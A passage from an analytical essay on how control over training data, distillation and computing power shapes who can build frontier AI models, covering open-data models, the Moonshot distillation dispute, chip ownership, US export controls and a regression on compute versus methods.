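| Model | Date | Parameters | Pretraining data | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (larger run) | June 2025 | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10^22 FLOP |
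| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | December 2025 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion tokens | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| K2-Horizon 375B | November 2026 | 375 billion, 23.6 billion per token | 15.1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |

The compute figures are rule-of-thumb estimates based on parameter and token counts. Ai2 tested several of these models alongside Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in April 2025 without its training data.

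| Test (score out of 100) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.9 | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 9.7 | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.2 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 |

Olmo performed close to Qwen overall after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Closed models were well ahead of both. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6 on AIME 2025 a month before Apertus came out, and Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9 on a subset of GPQA a month before Olmo 3.1 came out.

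K2-Horizon shows how much fully open models improved over the next year. On Toolathlon-Verified, which tests how well models use software tools, it scored 65.3, ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 59.9 and behind Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5 at 71.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 32.0, behind GLM-5.2 at 41.1 and Sonnet 5 at 41.3. Sonnet 5 wasn't Anthropic's best model, so the gap to the frontier was larger than these scores suggest.

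### How much of the gap could data explain?

A clean experiment would involve training a frontier-sized model on open data alone, but nobody has published one. Some of the gap between K2-Horizon and Kimi K3 comes from compute. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would have needed over four times as much compute as K2-Horizon even if both had trained on the same amount of text.

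But compute can't be the whole explanation, because Apertus used about six times as much as Olmo 3.1 and scored far lower. That comparison is a little unfair to Apertus, which was trained on text in 1,811 languages and wasn't trained to reason at length before answering. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 are easier to compare, because Ai2 made both at the same size and published their data. OLMo 2 scored 0.9 on AIME and Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1, so open data can evidently support large gains when the training method improves too.

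Much of the difference seems to come from the later stages of training. The K2 Team predicted that the best and worst of its three candidate mixes of pretraining data would differ by only about two points on average in a 32-billion-parameter model. Post-training had a far larger effect on the biggest model, raising its pass rate on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 37.8 to 70.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because all three mixes drew on data the team had already improved, and post-training changes the method as well as the data. Still, it suggests that closed developers gain more from expert tasks, environments and user records than from better web pages.

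Fully open models also depend partly on private data. Most of K2-Horizon's fine-tuning data came from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose developers don't publish theirs. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SK Telecom, also describes using stronger open models to write training data. Without those models, the published pipelines would probably produce worse data.

### Why developers keep their data private

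Publishing a dataset gives evidence to anyone who might sue. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In January 2026 music publishers sued the company over more than 20,000 songs, after the books case had exposed its downloads from pirate libraries. If Anthropic had published its data, the publishers could have found out about the downloads without the books case.

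Websites are also closing to AI crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking them by default on new customers' sites. This hurts newcomers most, since older developers keep the pages they have already collected. The loss may be modest for general knowledge. Fan and colleagues, whose 2025 research informed Apertus, trained small models with and without pages from sites that had opted out of crawling, and found almost no difference on general tests. Excluding the major publishers did make the models worse at biomedicine.

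Even developers with large collections report shortages. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's enterprise business, said in July 2026 that the world's usable training data had nearly run out. He claimed that Moonshot's new training algorithm gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as others would from 40 trillion. If that's right, better methods can partly replace data, and publishing old datasets helps competitors less than it used to.

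Another reason post-training data is a trade secret is that the tasks a laboratory commissions reveal which skills it is working on. Scale AI sold such tasks to several laboratories until Meta bought 49 per cent of it in June 2025. Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, then prepared to take its work elsewhere.

Privacy is the obstacle to publishing user records. In January 2026 a US judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had fought the order on privacy grounds, even though only the lawyers and experts in the case would see the conversations. Publishing such records would be much harder to defend.

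### Why selling answers also sells training data

Distillation gets around much of this secrecy. A developer sends a large set of prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and keeps the answers. The developer may discard answers that fail a test, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict each remaining answer one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

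Someone with the teacher's weights can also see the probability it assigned to every other token, which provides more information per answer. API customers usually see only the text, and some providers hide most of the model's reasoning. The text alone is still valuable. The main phase of K2-Horizon's fine-tuning used 280 billion tokens. At an illustrative $15 per million, buying that many tokens from an API would cost $4.2 million, a small fraction of the cost of building a leading system from scratch.

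Distillation also works on a hobbyist's budget. According to *Qwable v1* (lordx64, 2026), a Hugging Face user published a model in June 2026 that was based on Alibaba's Qwen and trained on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The training set had only 4,659 examples, which is enough to copy a way of working but probably not enough to transfer much of Fable's knowledge.

Providers can ban customers from training competing models, limit accounts and look for suspicious patterns. None of these measures removes the problem, because a customer who wants 1,000 bug fixes for a product buys the same thing as one who wants them for a training set.

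### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

*Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax earlier in 2026 of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. In February, Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. On 22 July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable 5. But Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, as Chow notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026).

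The US government objects only to some kinds of distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Kratsios calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objecting to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Several researchers replied that copyright doesn't protect a model's output, which makes it legally awkward to call the practice theft. Opening accounts under false names or breaking a provider's terms is stronger grounds for complaint.

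Moonshot's best-known answer was about timing. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joking that Fable went public on 1 July and that Moonshot had therefore trained K3 in 15 days. But lordx64 had posted the model trained on Fable's outputs by 15 June, so 1 July was probably the day Anthropic restored access after the interruption in June. Post-training can also be quick, and K2-Horizon's took less than two weeks. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable shaped K3's pretraining, but they don't rule out its use in post-training.

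A day before Kratsios's post, Huang had denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its design. Moonshot says changes to the architecture made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. 科技日报's *正听* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, makes the same case and cites the physicist Stephen Hsu, who called K3 an original architecture built from scratch. This rebuts the idea that Moonshot compressed someone else's model, but it is little evidence about what data K3 was trained on, since a model with a completely original architecture can still learn from Claude's answers.

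K3's test results are better evidence. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports an independent score of 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, above Claude Opus 4.8 at 55.7 and below Fable 5 at 59.9. On a long programming test, Moonshot measured K3 at 42 per cent and Fable at 35. A model trained only to imitate Claude would struggle to beat Fable, although one that was then trained by reinforcement learning might manage it. Even Dean Ball, a senior OpenAI employee who strongly criticised the release, accepted that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance.

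The quantities support his view. At a generous guess of 10,000 tokens each, the 3.4 million exchanges would total 34 billion tokens. That is a useful amount for fine-tuning but only about 0.2 per cent of the tokens used to pretrain K2-Horizon. So Moonshot may well have used Claude's answers to improve particular skills, but it must itself have done most of the work of building K3. Only Anthropic's account records and Moonshot's training data could show how much Claude contributed, and both are private.

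### What outsiders can check when data is open

Open data would have made that dispute much easier to settle. It has already exposed problems that nobody could have found in a private dataset. Nobel and colleagues report that an investigator found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset behind popular image generators.

Researchers also need the data to tell whether a result is real. Some found that rewarding a model at random during reinforcement learning improved its maths scores about as much as rewarding correct answers. One possible explanation was that the model had seen the test questions during earlier training, but researchers couldn't check because its developer hadn't published the data. Ai2 therefore released a version of Olmo for such experiments, after removing overlaps between its reinforcement learning data and its earlier training data.

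This kind of checking takes storage and search software but no large cluster, so universities, journalists and regulators can do it. Making a developer fix what they find still takes a court, a regulator or enough bad publicity.

### Which powers would open data transfer?

Releasing training data helps people adapt a model, but they can run one with only the weights and suitable chips. A hospital could add published medical examples to its own records when fine-tuning, and could check what a model had already learned about a rare disease. The weights are still more useful for adaptation than the data. Perplexity and Cursor adapted large models without seeing the original data.

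Open training data is cosmetic for almost everyone, because almost nobody has the chips to build the next frontier model. It matters to companies that have thousands of chips but lack a good corpus. Nvidia's data helped one such company train a large model, though not a frontier one. These companies would gain more if a leading laboratory released its expert tasks and practice environments than if they got another collection of web text. They would still lack the laboratory's user records, and the laboratory would keep collecting new ones.

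Open training data doesn't let anyone decide who may use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. But distillation weakens those companies' control over who benefits from their models, because a customer can train another model on the models' answers and release it to people the companies would have refused to serve.

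## Who owns the computing power, and what does it let them decide?

Anyone can copy code, weights and data, but a chip can do only one job at a time, and whoever controls it chooses the job. Chip makers, chip owners and the developers that use the chips each have some of this control, and they are often different companies. OpenAI, for example, is one of the largest users of AI chips but owns very few.

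### Who can make an AI chip?

An AI chip starts as a design, most often from Nvidia. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the circuits on silicon, with features smaller than a virus. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and TSMC joins the memory and processor in a single package.

| Stage | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
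| EUV lithography machines | ASML | All |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the supply |
| Design | Nvidia | Over 66% of AI compute in use in late 2025 |
| Design | Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Most of the rest; Huawei had about 6% of chips in 2025 |

Memory and packaging are the scarcest inputs to AI chips. In *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor circuits. Phones and PCs take much of the rest, so TSMC could switch some of its phone production to AI processors, though the processors would be useless without memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, all three memory makers have effectively sold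 out, and major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

In a shortage, a manufacturer can choose which customers to supply first, but it has less say over what happens after the sale. ASML, for example, sells its machines to chip factories and doesn't choose which AI developers get the chips. A government with authority over these companies can do more, because it can stop them from supplying a whole country.

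### Who owns the chips?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, and Meta about a tenth.

Nobody publishes a full list of chip owners, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip makers' sales and assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts chips on delivery, which can be months before anyone switches them on, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. It gives no error range for the 71 per cent figure.

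The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit, because it compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and serving users depends on other things too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured the usual way grew 2.6 times. Compute totals may therefore understate the advantage of owning the newest chips. Still, these problems don't look large enough to overturn the finding that five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

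The totals go out of date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in one quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

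### Who uses them?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or not. Epoch AI judges that each true figure has a 90 per cent chance of lying within the range shown.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mostly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
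| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mostly rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

The estimate of OpenAI's computing power has a firmer basis because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. For Google and Meta, the researchers had to judge how each company divides its chips between frontier models and other work, such as recommending videos. OpenAI's small estimated lead over Google DeepMind could easily be wrong.

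The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install. The five developers' share would then be 38 per cent. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share rises to 51 per cent, although the estimates for Google and Meta would probably fall too. So the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Smaller developers, recommendation systems and companies serving open-weight models are likely users of the rest.

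The leading developers' share has probably grown since then. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year, and it planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

Epoch AI describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. They would have about 80 per cent within five years. But long before then, they would run short of other companies' chips to take over, and could keep up that pace only if the whole industry built much faster.

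### What can a landlord do to a tenant?

Renting computing power lets a developer grow without first building data centres, but leaves it dependent on their owners. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* cites The Information's count of the deals Anthropic signed in the 11 months to September 2026. The deals covered at least 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, of which Amazon and Google were to supply 11.

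Both companies compete with Anthropic, as does Microsoft, another supplier. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its products. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They might also learn things about Anthropic's business that would help them compete.

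The investments give Amazon less control than their size suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's stake, worth about $74 billion on paper, consisted of nonvoting shares and convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders will largely keep control through a special share. Amazon also has a lot to lose by harming Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity, while Amazon invested another $5 billion.

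Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is a harder test, because SpaceX develops its own frontier models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equalled about half the computing power that SpaceX's AI business was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX evidently preferred the rent to keeping those chips from a rival. By October the two companies had signed further deals, worth up to $120.5 billion in total through 2029.

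But either side could cancel the May agreement with 90 days' notice. That is long enough to finish many training runs, but very little time to find other computing power for a service with millions of users. The threat of cancellation therefore gives SpaceX strong leverage, even if it never cancels.

Cloud providers have clearly influenced Anthropic's engineering. Amazon and Google rent out their own chips, and Anthropic spent years building software that divides its work among Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips. There is much less evidence that providers have influenced which models Anthropic builds or whom it serves. Forlini's account of the prospectus contains warnings but no example. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, since providers would probably apply such pressure in private, and a customer might drop a plan before its provider objected.

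Cursor is a clearer case of compute leading to control. It depended on SpaceX's chips to train its next model, and SpaceX later bought it.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on the companies that rent it computing power, including Google and Amazon. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it is leasing data centres and filling them with chips. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. Other companies are helping to finance the programme, with up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, describes the AI laboratories as becoming hyperscalers themselves.

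Anthropic's bills may constrain it more than any company that rents it computing power. Compute took 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, puts its spending commitments at more than $895 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030. Many of its customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time. Anthropic therefore can't easily decide to sell less, whatever its reasons.

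### How do developers divide their chips?

A developer must divide its compute among serving users, running experiments and training the models it will release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Experiments matter because discovering a mistake in a large training run is expensive. A laboratory with 20 ideas for improving a model can test each on a small model, retest the best few on a larger one, and put only the ones that still work into the final run. Most of the ideas will fail, but the laboratory has to pay for those tests too. A competitor who reads about the successful ideas can skip most of this work, which is one reason following the frontier costs less than leading it. But to find the next improvement, the competitor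 needs its own chips for experiments.

More compute lets a laboratory test more ideas at once and get results sooner. But chips used for research can't serve customers, whose payments fund the next purchase of chips. Moonshot faced this problem when demand for Kimi K3 forced it to stop taking new subscribers.

The line between research and inference is also becoming less clear, because researchers now use AI agents to write code and run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was recently doubling about every month. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log internal inference separately from inference for customers. Without separate logs, a laboratory could appear to be using its chips to serve customers while its own agents were using them for research.

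### How long would a large training run take?

Consider a training run of 10^26 FLOP, about 50 times as much as K2-Horizon's pretraining. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, the run takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days. Dividing by the number of chips gives the time.

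| H100s | Time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 990 years | The hospital's single server |
| 1,000 | About 8 years | Roughly the cluster that trained Olmo 3 |
| 100,000 | 29 days | A large frontier cluster |
| 870,000 | 3.3 days | Half of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 |

The times for large clusters are optimistic. Chips break down, and the more of them work on one model, the more time they spend waiting for data from each other. Also, no developer would stop all its other research for one run.

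At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $210 million on either 1,000 chips or 100,000. But on 1,000 chips it would take eight years, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. A newcomer therefore needs access to many chips at once to build a frontier model. Buying 100,000 H100s at their 2022 price of $34,000 each would have cost $3.4 billion, before buildings and electricity.

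### What happens when a government withholds chips?

US export controls are the best available evidence of what control over computing power lets its holder decide. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines and memory that China would need to make equally good chips.

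The controls have left China with far less compute. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute.

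Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. That implies China had around 2 million, not much more than OpenAI was using. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site relaying a South China Morning Post report, puts this capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

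In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggling, remote rental and distillation at the same time (Parekh, 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

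Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This is a worst-case prediction, and nobody yet knows how many licences the US government will grant. But the prediction fits the way laboratories use compute, because a company with fewer chips has to run its experiments one after another.

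The strongest counter-evidence is the quality of Chinese models. After four years of controls, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed model in early December 2026. Moonshot's reported gains from a more efficient architecture suggest that better methods can make up for some of the missing compute.

The training-time calculation helps explain how China can stay so close with a tenth of the world's compute. At the same efficiency as in the example, 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 36 days, so China has enough chips for a large final run. It has far fewer chips than it needs for trying out many ideas and serving many users, and the controls probably slow those activities more.

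But the models aren't good evidence that Chinese developers can do without American chips, since several of them relied on such chips. If the new rule works, the next generation of models will be a better test. Withholding chips also has a drawback for the United States. Parekh notes that Huawei has become central to China's AI industry, partly because its customers have fewer alternatives.

### Do free weights strengthen chip owners?

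Dean Ball and the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch argue that free weights move power to the people who own chips, while the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that free weights spread power. Who is right depends largely on how much competition there is to supply chips.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer pays $10 for answers from a closed model, and $6 of that goes to a cloud company for chip time. Then someone releases an equally good model for free. If many cloud companies compete to run it, the price should fall towards $6 and the customer saves the difference. If chips are scarce, the cloud companies can keep charging nearly $10 and collect money that used to go to the developer.

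Conditions in 2026 look more like the second case. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year, and that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Most of the companies that offered Kimi K3 soon after its release charged the same as Moonshot. Five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so Ball and Kirsch have a good case about who earns the money.

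Barak has a better case about independence, because people who use free weights can switch hosts, or run a smaller model on a laptop without a host. Chip owners also profit from closed models, as Anthropic's bills show, so keeping weights private wouldn't take away their power.

Free weights therefore seem to weaken model developers and strengthen chip owners as a group, but make users less dependent on any one of them. If the shortage eases, users should get more of the benefit.

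### Which powers come with computing power?

Someone who rents chips can run or adapt an open-weight model only while the lease lasts, so a hospital that can't risk an interruption has a reason to own its server.

Building the next frontier model takes so many chips that small transfers don't change who can do it. If a government gave every university 1,000 H100s, it would greatly help research, but the effect on who can build frontier models would be cosmetic. A company with experienced staff and good data could become a frontier developer if it had access to 100,000 chips, but only for as long as it kept that access.

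Chip owners also have some power to decide who gets access to models. A cloud company can refuse to serve a customer or decline to renew a developer's lease, although there is little public evidence of cloud companies using this power to direct what OpenAI or Anthropic do. The US government has used its control over chips much more openly, by deciding which countries' companies may buy or rent them.

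## Do computing power or better methods win the frontier?

Chinese developers have stayed about three months behind the frontier with roughly a tenth of the world's compute. Part of the explanation may be better methods, such as model designs, training procedures and ways of preparing data that get more out of each chip. Anyone who reads a good enough description of these methods can copy them.

A published method is more valuable the more it can replace compute. If the developer with the most compute always wins, full instructions for building a frontier model help only the few companies with enough chips to follow them. If methods matter more, a company with a modest cluster could catch up by learning what the leaders know, and the leaders' secrecy would hold it back more than its lack of chips.

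### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the most systematic attempt to separate the two. They collected the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They estimated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens:

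6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

They then fitted this equation to the data:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here p is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which accounts for gains getting harder near the top of the scale. The period effect is the progress that developers shared by a given date. The developer effect measures how much better one company does than small developers with the same compute. The remainder is what is specific to one model.

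The estimate of b was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. The period effect was 0.69 for models released from July 2024 onward, relative to those released before October 2023. Dividing this by b to convert it into compute gives 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), so the earlier models needed about 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score. By the same conversion, some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient.

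To see what advanced the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model at the start of their data, Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, and the estimated compute rose almost 5,000-fold.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
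| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

One analysis concludes that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. If so, publishing every method known in early 2025 would have done little to help a company that couldn't also get far more compute.

Compute matters less away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32 per cent of the differences in scores, while factors specific to individual models explain nearly half. Even after allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. A company that could reliably repeat its best work wouldn't produce such a wide range, so some of what looks like a secret method is probably luck, specialisation or experiment.

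### Weak points in the compute result

The analysis relies mainly on one benchmark, although a rerun with a maths test gave similar results. It also relies on guesses about closed models. OpenAI never published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues estimated it using inputs from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

They repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on such estimates. DeepSeek-V3 was then the best model, and they again found that compute contributed most. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what their formula gives if all 671 billion parameters are counted. V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so about 3 × 10^24 FLOP is more realistic. With that figure and the same value of b, compute's contribution falls from 1.5 to about 0.5, out of a total improvement of 1.8. The error may also explain why DeepSeek, well known for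 efficient training, came out as only slightly better than small developers.

The answer also changes with the choice of models. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. With the estimates for those models, the conversion formula makes shared progress equivalent to about 50 times the compute, instead of 7.5 times. Neither number is precise with so few models, but these models are the closest to the frontier.

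The most serious gap is that the analysis leaves out reasoning models, because nobody had good data on the compute they use while answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, so the data ends just as developers were shifting effort from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning. Adding ten reasoning models lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, but compute was still the largest factor.

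### Anthropic's account of 2026

By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates had usually been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

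The best evidence in his article concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. GPT-4.5, which Mertens and colleagues use to show the power of scale, had a lower loss than o3, a reasoning model with better post-training, but scored only 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, however, and without knowing how much went into o3, we can't credit the whole gain to methods.

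A limit of 10^26 FLOP also allows very large runs, since it is about 120 times the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. The word "most" allows for exceptions too. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic has confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a reply there points out that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, may have used more.

Anthropic has an interest in this claim being believed. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June the company has asked for legal duties to start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, and the disclosure supports that request. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Being seen as efficient also helps a company whose investors worry about its compute bills.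 But McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, and it is consistent with an earlier correction. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The claim is probably true, but outsiders can't check it or tell how far below 10^26 FLOP each model was.

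### What would overestimated compute do to the regression?

If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the compute that Mertens and colleagues assumed, the contribution of scale would fall by 0.79, from 2.9 to 2.1, and the contribution of methods would rise by the same amount. Scale would still account for most of the improvement of 2.5 from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Its share would fall below half only if the compute estimate were more than a hundred times too high.

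The comparison between companies is less reliable. If outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute by a factor of ten, the regression would make its methods look ten times less efficient than they were. An error like this would make a company with excellent secret methods look like one that simply had a lot of chips.

If compute is overestimated mainly for the largest models, the top of the compute scale would also be stretched, and each tenfold increase would appear to achieve less. This may partly explain why the slope was flatter for large models. These overestimates would hardly affect the slope for the full sample, because only 16 of the 809 models depend on outside estimates.

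The two accounts also cover different years. Scale explains the frontier well up to early 2025, when compute grew enormously and reasoning models were new. By Kaplan's figures, it explains 2026 less well, at least at Anthropic. OpenAI's recent progress is harder to interpret. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, but a falling loss can come from larger runs, better methods or both.

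### Why some methods only pay off at scale

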